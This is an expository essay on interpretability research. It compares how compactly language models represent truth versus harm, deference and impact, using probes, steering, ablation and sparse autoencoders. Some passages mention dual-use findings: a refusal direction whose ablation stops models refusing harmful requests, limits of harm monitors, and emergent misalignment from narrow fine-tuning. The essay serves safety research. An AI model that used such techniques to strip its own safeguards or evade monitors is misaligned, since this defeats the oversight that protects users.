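# How compactly language models represent truth, harm, deference and impact

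## The question and the tools for studying it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It turns each token it reads (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer before producing the next token. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such networks, look for human concepts in those numbers, and truth is among the most studied. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran Llama-2 models on thousands of simple statements. They found that in the larger models, a single direction, from the average false statement to the average true one, largely separates the two. Classifiers trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another sorted true from false statements about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy.

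Harm looks messier. Racial abuse, a fake job advert and instructions for building a weapon are all harmful, but it is hard to say what they share beyond somebody's judgement that they are bad. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) split "harmful" into 55 subconcepts and trained a separate classifier for each. "Good" covers an even more mixed collection. Do concepts about what is true or known also take up fewer dimensions inside the models than concepts about what is good, bad or important?

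A language model might represent a concept with a compact core, meaning a small set of directions that works across all the concept's domains. The same directions would then represent truth in geography, arithmetic and medicine. Alternatively, the concept might be a diffuse cluster of many partly related directions, such as one for harm from scams and another for harm from weapons, with no small set shared across domains. The phrase "compact core" comes from Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, which raised the possibility that deference to human correction has one.

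We can't assume that truth fits the first picture and harm the second. Shah and colleagues found that their 55 harm directions nearly coincide. At all but one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the 55 taken together. This is weak evidence that the model represents harm compactly. All 55 classifiers used the same small set of harmless prompts for contrast, so the shared direction may partly reflect peculiarities of those prompts. Average accuracy also fell from 0.90 to 0.65 on prompts from other datasets.

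The answer affects how people train and monitor these models. If harm has a compact core, a developer who corrects a model on some kinds of harm can hope that the correction will extend to the others, and a monitor can use very few numbers per prompt. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) demonstrates a simple monitor of this kind, which measures how far each layer's activity points along one harm direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score rises steadily through the middle layers for harmful prompts and stays near zero for benign ones. The same pattern appeared in three other model families. If harm is a diffuse cluster, the same monitor may miss any kind of harm absent from its training data, and its good score on familiar kinds would not reveal the problem.

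### The tools, on one example

When a language model processes the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada", it holds a vector of several thousand numbers for each token at every layer. Researchers usually read this vector, called an activation, from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. To find which activations matter, Marks and Tegmark ran Llama-2-13B on this sentence and on the same sentence with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They copied single activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and checked whether the model's output moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Activations at the end of the sentence were among those that moved it, so the activation at the full stop can represent the whole statement.

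A direction is an arrow of length one in this space. If h is the activation and v is the direction, the dot product h·v is a single number that gives the activation's position along v. A concept is linearly represented if that number tracks it, as when the number is high for the Toronto sentence and low for the Chicago one.

The simplest way to find such a direction is difference in means, which averages the model's activations over many true city statements and subtracts the average over many false ones. The method works for any concept with two sides, and *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses it for valid, plausible and harmless text. That study sorts the examples by the model's own answers, so the resulting direction tracks what the model treats as valid, which can differ from what is valid.

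A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled activations. Training finds the weights that best separate true statements from false ones, and their direction may differ from that of the line between the two groups' average activations. If city size varies a lot among the true statements, for example, the probe's direction will tilt away from city size, because that variation would add noise to its scores. Researchers often measure a probe's performance by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

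Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs, so that h becomes h + av. The experimenter then checks how the model responds, for example whether it now labels the Chicago sentence TRUE. Marks and Tegmark took a difference-in-means direction from city statements and added it while Llama-2-13B judged false statements about Spanish words. This moved the model 77% of the way to treating them as true. A direction from an ordinary trained probe moved it 13% of the way, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

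In ablation, the experimenter instead subtracts the part of the activation h that lies along v, leaving h − (h·v)v, and checks whether a behaviour disappears. In the standard demonstration, described in *HARC* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found a direction whose removal stops models refusing harmful requests and whose addition makes them refuse harmless ones.

Unlike the methods above, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require the researcher to name a concept in advance. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many latents at once. The activation over the Chicago full stop might be rewritten as a sum of latents for "North American city", "end of sentence" and, if the SAE has learned one, "false claim".

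The dictionary can hold more items than the activation has dimensions, because the directions don't have to be at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that if few features are active at a time, one layer can store exponentially more features than it has neurons, in a form that later layers can easily read. A model therefore has room to spread a concept over many directions, so we can't expect compact representations on the grounds that space is limited.

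### What each tool can show

A successful probe shows that a model contains some information, but not that the model uses it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) illustrates this with three models that sometimes flip their answers. In one, a direction with a probe score of 0.632 beat a properly constructed chance baseline, but ablating it had no effect. Ablating a direction that scored 0.710 in another model also had no effect. In the third, ablating a direction that scored 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points.

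Steering can provide evidence that a direction is sufficient for a behaviour, and ablation that it is necessary, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attaches conditions to both. Adding a direction can produce a behaviour by skipping the steps that would normally lead to it. Removing one can eliminate a behaviour on the tested inputs even though another feature would have compensated on different inputs.

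The best direction for reading a concept may also differ from the best one for steering it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a continuous range of directions, from an optimised probe to the difference in means, for both reading and steering, while holding the disturbance to unrelated text fixed. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked best with directions nearer the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Anyone counting a concept's dimensions therefore has to say whether the count is for reading or steering.

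Ablation has a worse problem, because deleting one direction often deletes no information, as Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe*. If a model stores the same fact in two coordinates and the probe reads only the first, zeroing that coordinate makes the probe fail, but a new probe can recover the fact from the second without loss. In small networks that tracked bracket depth and similar quantities, a refitted probe stayed within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang proposes removing directions until no linear probe beats chance, then comparing the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. *Many Are My Names* (2026) finds a similar weakness in ablating single SAE latents, because a model can rebuild the missing information from other tokens.

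Shah and colleagues ablated each of their harm directions, trained new probes, and found that the new probes still worked well. Recovery after a single ablation shows that the concept is represented redundantly, but it doesn't show whether the concept is compact or diffuse. Jiang got the same result for bracket counting, which is a sharply defined concept.

### The linear representation hypothesis and its exceptions

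Most of this work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which in its basic form holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to expect this: networks consist largely of operations that handle directions with little distortion, and directions survive the rescaling that models apply between layers. It also calls the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are represented this way, almost certainly false.

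The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that some features are represented linearly, has the opposite problem. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that no counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some". They want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for each claim, and whether it concerns the presence of a representation or its use. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in what they count as the same representation.

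A probe's accuracy can depend on how researchers define the feature. Lee and colleagues cite a network that plays the board game Othello. Probes for black and white pieces were only 62–75% accurate, but when researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99% with no change to the network. A concept such as harm could likewise look diffuse because the researchers' categories differ from the ones the model uses.

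Some features need more than one dimension, however they are labelled. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped similar SAE dictionary items in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and found the days of the week arranged in order around one circle and the months around another. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its axes splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of places can be split into independent parts, but a circle cannot, because a point's position on one axis limits where it can lie on the other. Altering the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed the models' answers to problems such as counting forward from a given weekday, which shows that the models use them.

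Engels and colleagues still call these features linear in one sense, because each circle lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. A compact core can therefore have two or three dimensions. Weekdays take two dimensions and have nothing to do with values, so a second dimension doesn't show that a concept is value-laden.

Compactness can also vary with the model and the data. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds that truth is one-dimensional in small models, but the separation drops from an AUROC of 0.795 on facts the model often knows to 0.656 on a more ambiguous set. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma spreads its self-harm signal across the activation space, and attributes this to the model rather than the dataset.

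### Epistemic and value-laden concepts

An epistemic concept concerns what is true, known or uncertain. Whether a value-laden concept applies depends on what is good, bad, permitted or important. In the online article *value laden*, the test is whether someone would need a great deal of information about human goals to apply the concept reliably. The article's example is a cancer cure with no important side effects. Blood chemistry alone does not show which side effects are important, since a 5% rise in a thyroid hormone probably does not count, but a 5% rise in serotonin that changes the patient's mood does.

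Philosophers have long doubted that there is a sharp line between description and evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts thin terms such as "good" and "wrong", which describe little, with thick terms such as "cruel" and "selfish", which both describe and evaluate. John McDowell argued that the two parts of a thick concept cannot be separated, because an outsider who cannot grasp a community's sexual morality could not predict what its members will call lewd.

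If McDowell is right, no purely factual description picks out what a thick concept covers. A model may still represent the concept compactly. If it learns from text written by people who share the evaluative outlook behind the concept, it may learn the evaluation too and store it along a single direction. Because a concept can take a long description to specify and still be easy to read from the model, the formal measures of compactness need to be distinguished.

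Several concepts that matter for AI, including honesty, are hard to classify as descriptive or evaluative. The encyclopedia lists "honest" as a term that might be purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The philosopher Dougherty holds that honest acts "aim at the truth", which makes honesty a norm with an epistemic goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) separates what lying is from whether it is wrong. Marks and Tegmark excluded deception from their study, so it does not show that a direction that tracks true statements also tracks whether a speaker is honest.

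Judging harmfulness involves both prediction and evaluation. A model can learn facts from biology about what a substance does to the body, but whether to call the substance poison also depends on how bad those effects are. *value laden* observes that people disagree about vodka, for example. Risk also combines prediction and evaluation. In one of the senses listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a risk is the probability of an unwanted event, which is an epistemic matter, multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be.

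Sycophancy means departing from the truth to please someone. If a model agrees with a user who insists that Chicago is in Canada, we can detect the sycophancy by checking the facts, but if it calls a user's mediocre poem brilliant, we have to judge the poem's quality.

The difference between epistemic and value-laden concepts is therefore one of degree. Truth in plain statements is closest to the epistemic end. Deference comes next, because flattery depends on what is true, while obedience and corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction or shutdown) depend on who gave an instruction and whose instructions ought to count. Impact falls between the two ends, because the size of a change is close to a plain fact but its importance is not. *Value laden* suggests that "impact" might have a simple core even though "bad impact" has none. Harm is the most value-laden, although judging it also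 involves prediction. If compactness follows this ordering, truth should need the fewest directions and harm the most, and a model should represent the size of a change more compactly than its importance.

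## Four ways to measure how compact a concept is

Whether truth takes up fewer dimensions than harm depends partly on what we measure. We could count the directions that linear probes need to read the concept (its readout dimension), the directions an experimenter needs to control the related behaviour (its steering dimension), or the SAE latents that respond to it. We could also estimate how much information it takes to specify the concept in full (its description length). These measures can differ for the same concept in the same model.

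### Readout dimension

One way to count readable directions is to find one, remove it and look for another. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) turned this into an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict a label, then removes that classifier's direction from the activations. It trains a new classifier on what is left and repeats until no classifier beats guessing the more common label.

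Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from word embeddings, which are vectors for single words. A linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before the procedure and 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds. They concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions. A small nonlinear network could still recover gender with 85% accuracy, so INLP had removed only the gender information that linear classifiers could use.

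INLP's high count reflected the algorithm more than the concept. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the difference-in-means direction, and this single projection hid gender about as well as the 10 to 15 that INLP needed. INLP's classifier sets its boundary mostly from the points closest to it, so each round can leave much of the gap between the two groups' averages in place.

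*LEACE* (2023) proves that removing one direction from the activations is always enough to stop linear probes from predicting a yes/no label. Its central theorem is that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the two classes have the same average activation.

A probe can't achieve a lower training loss than a constant guess if both classes have the same average activation, μ. The probe, with weights w, gives activation x the score b + w·x, so both classes have the average score b + w·μ. Training minimises a convex loss, a penalty whose graph never bends downwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average penalty over a class is at least the penalty at the class's average score, so the probe's loss is at least the loss from always outputting b + w·μ. If the class averages differ, giving a constant guess a small weight along their difference reduces the loss.

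Hiding a yes/no label therefore only requires making two averages equal. If d is the difference between them, deleting every activation's component along d moves both averages to the same point. This works however complicated the concept is, so on one fixed dataset, truth, harm and "mentions an elephant" are all one-dimensional. With k classes, k − 1 directions are enough. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, an older language model, *LEACE* removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and still left the parts of speech readable above the baseline.

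The LEACE edit also moves the activations less, in mean squared distance, than any other linear edit that hides the label. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, deletes the direction that correlates with the label, and reverses the rescaling. In symbols, x becomes x − W⁺PW(x − μ), where μ is now the overall average, W does the rescaling, W⁺ reverses it and P projects onto the direction to be deleted.

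"Hidden" here means only hidden from a fully trained logistic probe, and a simple threshold may still detect the concept. Suppose three true statements sit at −1, −1 and 2 on a line and three false ones at 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, so the probe outputs a constant, yet the rule "negative means true" gets four of the six right. He, Li and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, that some linear scores can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the group averages are equal.

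### Why the cases have to vary

More dimensions can show up when we look at different kinds of cases separately. Imagine a model whose activations have just two coordinates, x and y. It marks truth in geography along x and truth in medicine along y:

| Statements | Activation (x, y) | x + y | x − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, geography | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| False, geography | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| True, medicine | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
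| False, medicine | (0, −1) | −1 | 1 |

With equal numbers of each kind, the true statements average (0.5, 0.5) and the false ones (−0.5, −0.5). The difference between these averages is the direction (1, 1), and x + y measures position along it. Deleting that direction leaves only x − y, on which true and false statements both average zero. A probe trained on the mixture therefore fails, and INLP and LEACE both give a count of one.

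But a probe trained on geography alone still works perfectly, because true geography statements have x − y = 1 and false ones have x − y = −1. A probe trained on medicine alone also works, with the sign reversed. To hide truth within each subject, we have to give that subject's true and false statements the same average, which requires deleting both directions.

This gives an exact version of readout dimension. Each kind of case has a difference, which is its average positive activation minus its average negative one. The readout dimension is the number of independent directions among these differences. It is one if the differences all lie along the same line, and two in the example.

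A single direction may still separate the concept's classes fairly well when the readout dimension is higher than one. In the table, x + y sorts all four groups correctly, but it does worse than a single-subject probe when the activations are noisy. If they scatter around these points with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a geography probe along x has an AUROC of 0.92, while the shared probe along x + y has 0.84. The shared probe would also be useless for a third subject with its own axis. Transfer to kinds of cases left out of training is therefore better evidence of a compact core than success on a mixture the probe was trained on.

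Ravfogel and colleagues warned that gender could be hidden across a whole set of biographies while a classifier could still recover it among the nurses. This pattern appeared in image models when He and colleagues applied LEACE to the representations of hospital chest X-rays to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with the diagnosis. The tube remained detectable among patients who shared a diagnosis. They addressed this by equalising the averages within each diagnosis group, as the two-subject example requires. The theorem concerns vectors in general, so this also applies to language models.

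In practice, researchers also need a cut-off, because averages from finite samples contain some error. The measured differences will almost never line up exactly, even if the true ones do. Shah and colleagues' finding that their harm directions nearly coincide depends on such a cut-off, and a stricter one could have given a higher count.

### Steering dimension

Since a model may not use what a probe can read, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, instead count the directions needed to control a behaviour. They start from contrasting pairs of texts, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and extract k directions v₁, …, v_k from the differences. They then intervene on an activation h in two ways:

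- To induce the behaviour, they add the directions: h becomes h + a₁v₁ + … + a_kv_k, where the numbers a₁ to a_k set the strengths.
- To suppress it, they ablate them: h becomes h − Ph, where Ph is the part of h that lies in the space the k directions span.

The adding score, S_add(k), is the share of responses that show the behaviour and are coherent, on prompts that would not normally produce it. The ablation score, S_abl(k), is the share that lack the behaviour and are coherent, on prompts that normally would produce it. A behaviour has steering dimension t if both scores meet two conditions:

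- S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for every k from 1 up to t − 1, so control never gets worse as directions are added up to t.
- S(k) ≈ S(t) for every k ≥ t, so further directions add little or nothing.

The two-subject example shows why the definition needs both interventions. Adding one direction is enough to make the model treat false statements in both subjects as true, but removing the distinction between true and false takes two. Suppose later layers use x to classify geography statements and y to classify medical ones. Adding (2, 2) moves a false geography statement from (−1, 0) to (1, 2), so the model now treats it as true. The same addition works on false medical statements. Ablating that direction moves a true geography statement to (0.5, −0.5) and a false one to (−0.5, 0.5), so the later layers can still distinguish them by x, though the signal is half as strong.

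A behaviour that appears in 20% of responses at every value of k meets both conditions at t = 1, but nobody would say that one direction controls it. Wang and colleagues therefore also require control to be reliable, though they don't set a percentage. The number of directions also depends on the extraction method, since a better method might find a smaller set that works. Ablating more directions can also garble a model's output, and incoherent responses count as failures, so the score may fall for reasons unrelated to the concept. Wang and colleagues applied the definition to two kinds of refusal and got different answers.

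Reading and steering are closely related mathematically. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ablating a steering direction is the special case of LEACE in which activations average zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. Real activations are far from meeting these conditions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports activations with an effective dimensionality below 100 in a space of 8,192 dimensions.

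Their study also includes a case where the two measures give different results. They ran INLP on several kinds of truth at once to find directions that read truth across all of them, then on each kind separately to find directions specific to it. Steering along the specific directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but steering along the general direction slightly reduced performance. Measured by reading, truth seems to have a shared core in this model, but that core doesn't seem to drive the model's answers.

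### Number of SAE latents

We could measure how compact a concept is by finding the smallest number of SAE latents a linear classifier needs to recover it. However, this number depends on the SAE's dictionary as well as the model.

Suppose all harmful prompts share a direction h, and scams, weapons and abuse each add a separate direction. All four directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. A weapons prompt has the activation h + w, where w is the weapons direction, and the activations of harmless prompts have no component along any of the four. One probe along h separates every harmful prompt from every harmless one.

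If the SAE has room for only one latent, the best one it can learn points mostly along h, and a researcher would label it "harm". With room for three, the SAE can learn one latent for each combination, such as h + w scaled to length one. It can then reconstruct every harmful prompt exactly with a single active latent. The SAE no longer has a general harm latent, although the model hasn't changed. Researchers call this feature splitting.

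Adding a fourth latent would not necessarily give the SAE a separate latent for the general direction, h. The SAE could learn h and the three specific directions separately, but it would then need two latents, each with a weight of 1, to reconstruct a weapons prompt. A common form of SAE training penalises the total weight, which would be 2. The combined latent reconstructs the same prompt with a weight of √2 (about 1.41), so this form of training favours it.

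Feature absorption makes a general latent miss some of the cases it should cover. If the SAE has a latent for h and another for the weapons combination, the general latent will fire on scams and abuse but not on weapons, because the weapons latent already includes h. Someone reading the dictionary might conclude that the model doesn't represent weapons as harmful, even though a probe along h would show that it does.

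A comparison between truth and harm therefore has to use the same SAE dictionary for both, and even then the comparison may be unfair. If the SAE's training text covers many common types of harm and few types of falsehood, the dictionary may split harm more finely for that reason alone.

The choice of cut-off matters too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* uses an SAE with 2 million latents, trained on a middle layer of GPT-4o. The researchers compared each latent's activity before and after fine-tuning the model to give bad advice, ranked the latents by the change, and focused on the 1,000 whose activity fell the most. They then steered the model with these latents to find out which ones matter. The 1,000 is therefore the size of a shortlist and doesn't estimate how many latents the behaviour involves.

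### Description length

A debate under the forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* concerns whether goodness is a simple concept if one direction can both read and steer a model's judgement of good and bad. The post argues that an AI can learn human values only because evolution shaped human motivation through a small number of narrow channels. One commenter pointed out that training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as flawed code, can make it behave badly in many other ways, and that one or a few directions often control the change. The commenter inferred that a model's understanding of morality takes up an extremely small subspace.

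Another commenter objected that models probably also have only one or a few directions for "elephant". That doesn't mean we could explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them by sending one 16-bit number. The number is useful only to a system that has already learned what elephants are. Likewise, a goodness direction shows where the model's current internal state falls on a scale the model has already learned, but it doesn't describe that scale.

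The first commenter accepted this and replied that the content must be in the weights that respond to the direction, which connect goodness to everything else the model has learned. These weights are finite, since a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in 8 gigabytes and holds a decent approximation of goodness along with much else. The commenter suggested that the fraction of the weights that deal with a concept would be its real encoding length, but had no way to measure that fraction.

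A concept that a model represents with few directions isn't necessarily simple, because the model is needed to interpret those directions. If activations have 4,096 coordinates, storing a direction at 16 bits per coordinate takes about 8 kilobytes, roughly a millionth of the size of an 8-gigabyte model. The model and the direction together are a finite description of goodness, which answers the worry that no machine could ever hold it. But the same 8-gigabyte limit applies to every concept the model represents, so it can't show which is more compact.

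Description length also depends on how much computing power the recipient has. A third commenter pointed out that with unlimited computing power, a few bits might be enough to specify human values, because simple physical laws ultimately generated the data people learn from. A useful measure therefore has to assume realistic limits on computation.

A measure of description length also has to specify what the recipient already knows. A truth direction is no more self-contained than a goodness direction, since judging whether Chicago is in Canada takes knowledge of geography, and judging every statement would take knowledge of everything. Describing truth to a recipient who knows nothing would therefore take an enormous amount of information. If the recipient already knows all the facts, truth takes very little more to describe, but harm still requires information about which outcomes people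 mind and how much. This is close to the test for value-laden concepts in *value laden*. Truth is most clearly simpler than harm in this sense, which counting directions doesn't measure.

### Controls for a fair comparison

Many things besides a concept's structure can change these counts. For example, if the harmful prompts in a study were also longer or ruder than the harmless ones, a "harm" direction might reflect length or rudeness instead. One safeguard is to use matched pairs of prompts. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", which differ in one content word. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what the two sentences share.

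Even well-matched pairs can mislead if the researcher reads the activation in the wrong place. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* tests this by reading activations at the last token of sentences with and without a full stop. With the full stop, both sentences in a pair end in the same token, so any difference there must come from what the model has computed about the earlier words. Without it, the last tokens are "star" and "planet", so the difference between the activations also includes the difference between those two words.

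The study measured dimensionality by how much better a full linear probe did than a single axis. When each statement ended with a full stop, the mean gap in AUROC was 0.094. Without the full stop, the gap fell to 0.016, and in one model it vanished. Truth then looked compact, almost one-dimensional, because the axis was partly picking up which word came last. The problem also appeared in the embeddings, before the model had done any processing. AUROC there should be exactly 0.500, but without the full stop it averaged 0.534 across six models.

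Layer choice creates another bias, since the best of several dozen layers will look good partly by luck. Researchers should pick the layer on one set of pairs and report the score on another, without splitting a pair between the two. They can estimate how much luck still raises the score by shuffling the labels. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* randomly swaps "true" and "false" within pairs and repeats the whole analysis, including the search over layers, 200 times. On 45 pairs of common facts, the shuffled data gave a mean AUROC of 0.588, and 5% of the runs exceeded 0.664, so a score of 0.6 on a set this small would not be evidence of a truth direction.

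However, shuffling the labels within pairs doesn't check the number of dimensions. The study finds its axis with singular value decomposition, which ignores the order of the sentences in each pair, so swapping their labels leaves the axis and the spread around it unchanged. A control for that number would need pairs that differ by one word but not in truth, such as two true sentences about the Sun.

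Random directions are the natural baseline for ablation and steering. When *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, random removal raised the error from 0.90 to 0.99, so researchers can't assume the baseline is harmless. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that INLP improved some measures of word similarity and bias more than their single projection did, but they got the same improvements by adding random projections to their own method. This suggests that INLP's extra rounds were not removing more gender information.

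Finally, the two concepts need equally varied examples, because the readout dimension can't exceed the number of kinds of cases in the study. A dataset with five kinds of truth can yield at most five dimensions, while one with 55 kinds of harm could yield 55, so harm might look more diffuse only because someone divided it more finely. A fair test would use the same number of kinds for each concept, similar numbers of prompts, the same method of building contrasts and the same cut-off for counting a direction.

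## Truth in plain statements

Much of what researchers know about truth in language models comes from sets of simple statements that Marks and Tegmark assembled in 2023. Each set has one topic and one template. For example, "The city of [city] is in [country]" gave one true and one false sentence for each of several hundred large cities. They drew the false countries at the same frequencies as the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. Statements in other sets gave translations of Spanish words, compared two numbers, added "not", or joined two city sentences with "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark kept the statements easy so that they could study how a model represents truth separately from whether it knows a fact.

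The results depended on model size. In Llama-2-7B, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the sentence contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true comparisons separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both.

### Truth or plausibility?

A supposed truth direction might only track how likely a sentence is, since language models learn to predict text and true sentences are often more predictable. In the city set, a sentence's truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability Llama-2-70B gives it. For Spanish translations, the correlation is 0.95. Adding "not" reverses the correlation, to −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish translations, because the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France.

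Marks and Tegmark used this reversal as a test. They trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These plausibility probes did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where true sentences tend to be improbable. The larger models therefore represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

The steering results are less clear. The city direction moved Llama-2-13B 77% of the way to treating false Spanish translations as true, where 100% means treating them as confidently as real truths. This was only slightly better than the plausibility direction, at 70%. In the 70B model, the plausibility direction did better than the city direction (68% against 58%), but it was much worse at making true statements look false (27% against 89%). Spanish translations are a poor test for distinguishing truth from plausibility,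 given the 0.95 correlation between them. A direction from city statements together with their negations beat plausibility in both models, at 85% and 81%. This is better evidence that the models use a representation of truth, because plausibility cannot explain truth in both the statements and their negations.

None of these experiments separates truth from what people commonly believe. All the statements are uncontroversial, so the two never come apart.

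### The trouble with "not"

Probes trained only on affirmative sentences often fail on sentences negated with "not". To explain this, *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposes that models represent truth along two directions. Position along a general truth direction shows whether a sentence is true, with or without "not". Position along a polarity direction also separates true sentences from false ones, but the two groups switch sides when the sentences are negated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) re-examines this explanation.

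Suppose the general direction is (1, 0) and the polarity direction is (0, 1.5). A difference-in-means probe fitted on affirmative sentences points along (1, 1.5), so it gives the activation (x, y) a score of x + 1.5y:

| Sentence | Activation | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 |
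| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 |

The probe misclassifies both negated sentences. This happens whenever the polarity part is larger than the general part. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences fixes it. The true sentences then average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference in means is the general direction, which classifies all four sentences correctly.

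Francesco Vicidomini, an independent researcher, measured such a reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*. An axis fitted on affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the axis still separates true from false, but with the sign reversed. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated sentences.

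Vicidomini also compared the truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences. Their cosine was −0.415, where 1 means identical directions, 0 means right angles and −1 means opposite directions. In the example, the directions are (1, 1.5) and (1, −1.5), and their cosine is (1 − 2.25)/(1 + 2.25), or −0.385. The two cosines are close, so the polarity part in the model Vicidomini tested is about one and a half times as large as the general part.

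The name "polarity direction" is slightly misleading. The two sentences in the table with a positive y are "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Both pair Paris with the right country, so y tracks whether the city and country belong together, whether or not the sentence is negated. Marks and Tegmark had guessed at such a feature and called it "close association".

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, separated this feature from the presence of "not". They took four versions of each city sentence, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not", and searched Llama-2-7B for the directions along which the versions differ most consistently. They found three directions at right angles to one another: one tracks whether the whole sentence is true, another whether it would be true without "not", and the third whether it contains "not".

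Across affirmative and negated sentences, truth therefore has a readout dimension of two, although the general direction alone is enough to classify every sentence.

Further evidence for a second dimension is weaker. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the directions that a multiclass probe uses for "is true" and "is false". If these were exact opposites, their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they fill, would be about 1. It was 1.73 for one type of probe and 1.93 for another. But a multiclass probe has at least three classes. If true statements sit at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and a third class at (0, 1), the "is true" and "is false" directions will both point partly away from the third class, so they won't be exact opposites even though true and false statements differ along a single line.

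### How the count changes with depth

Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a passing stage in the model's processing. They trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities classified such sentences almost perfectly from layer 4, but their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. Probes at the middle layers did well on both.

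They also measured how much of the truth-related variation lies along each direction. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the general direction dominated and the polarity direction's share shrank. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in Llama-2-13B, where the axes for city sentences and their negations started out opposite, then became perpendicular and finally aligned.

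This order makes sense if the model first looks up whether Paris belongs with France and only then combines the answer with "not". In the example, the order corresponds to shrinking the 1.5. When that number is 1, the truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences are at right angles, and when it is 0, they coincide.

The stage doesn't end at the same depth in every model. In Vicidomini's experiment the reversal was still strong at layer 14 of 28, while Schouten and Bloem found all three directions at layer 16 of 32. Model size may explain some of the difference, since Qwen2.5-1.5B is by far the smallest of these models. A dimension count from one layer can't establish how compactly a model represents truth. The same is true for harm, and comparing the two at one fixed layer could measure truth before the model has finished computing it.

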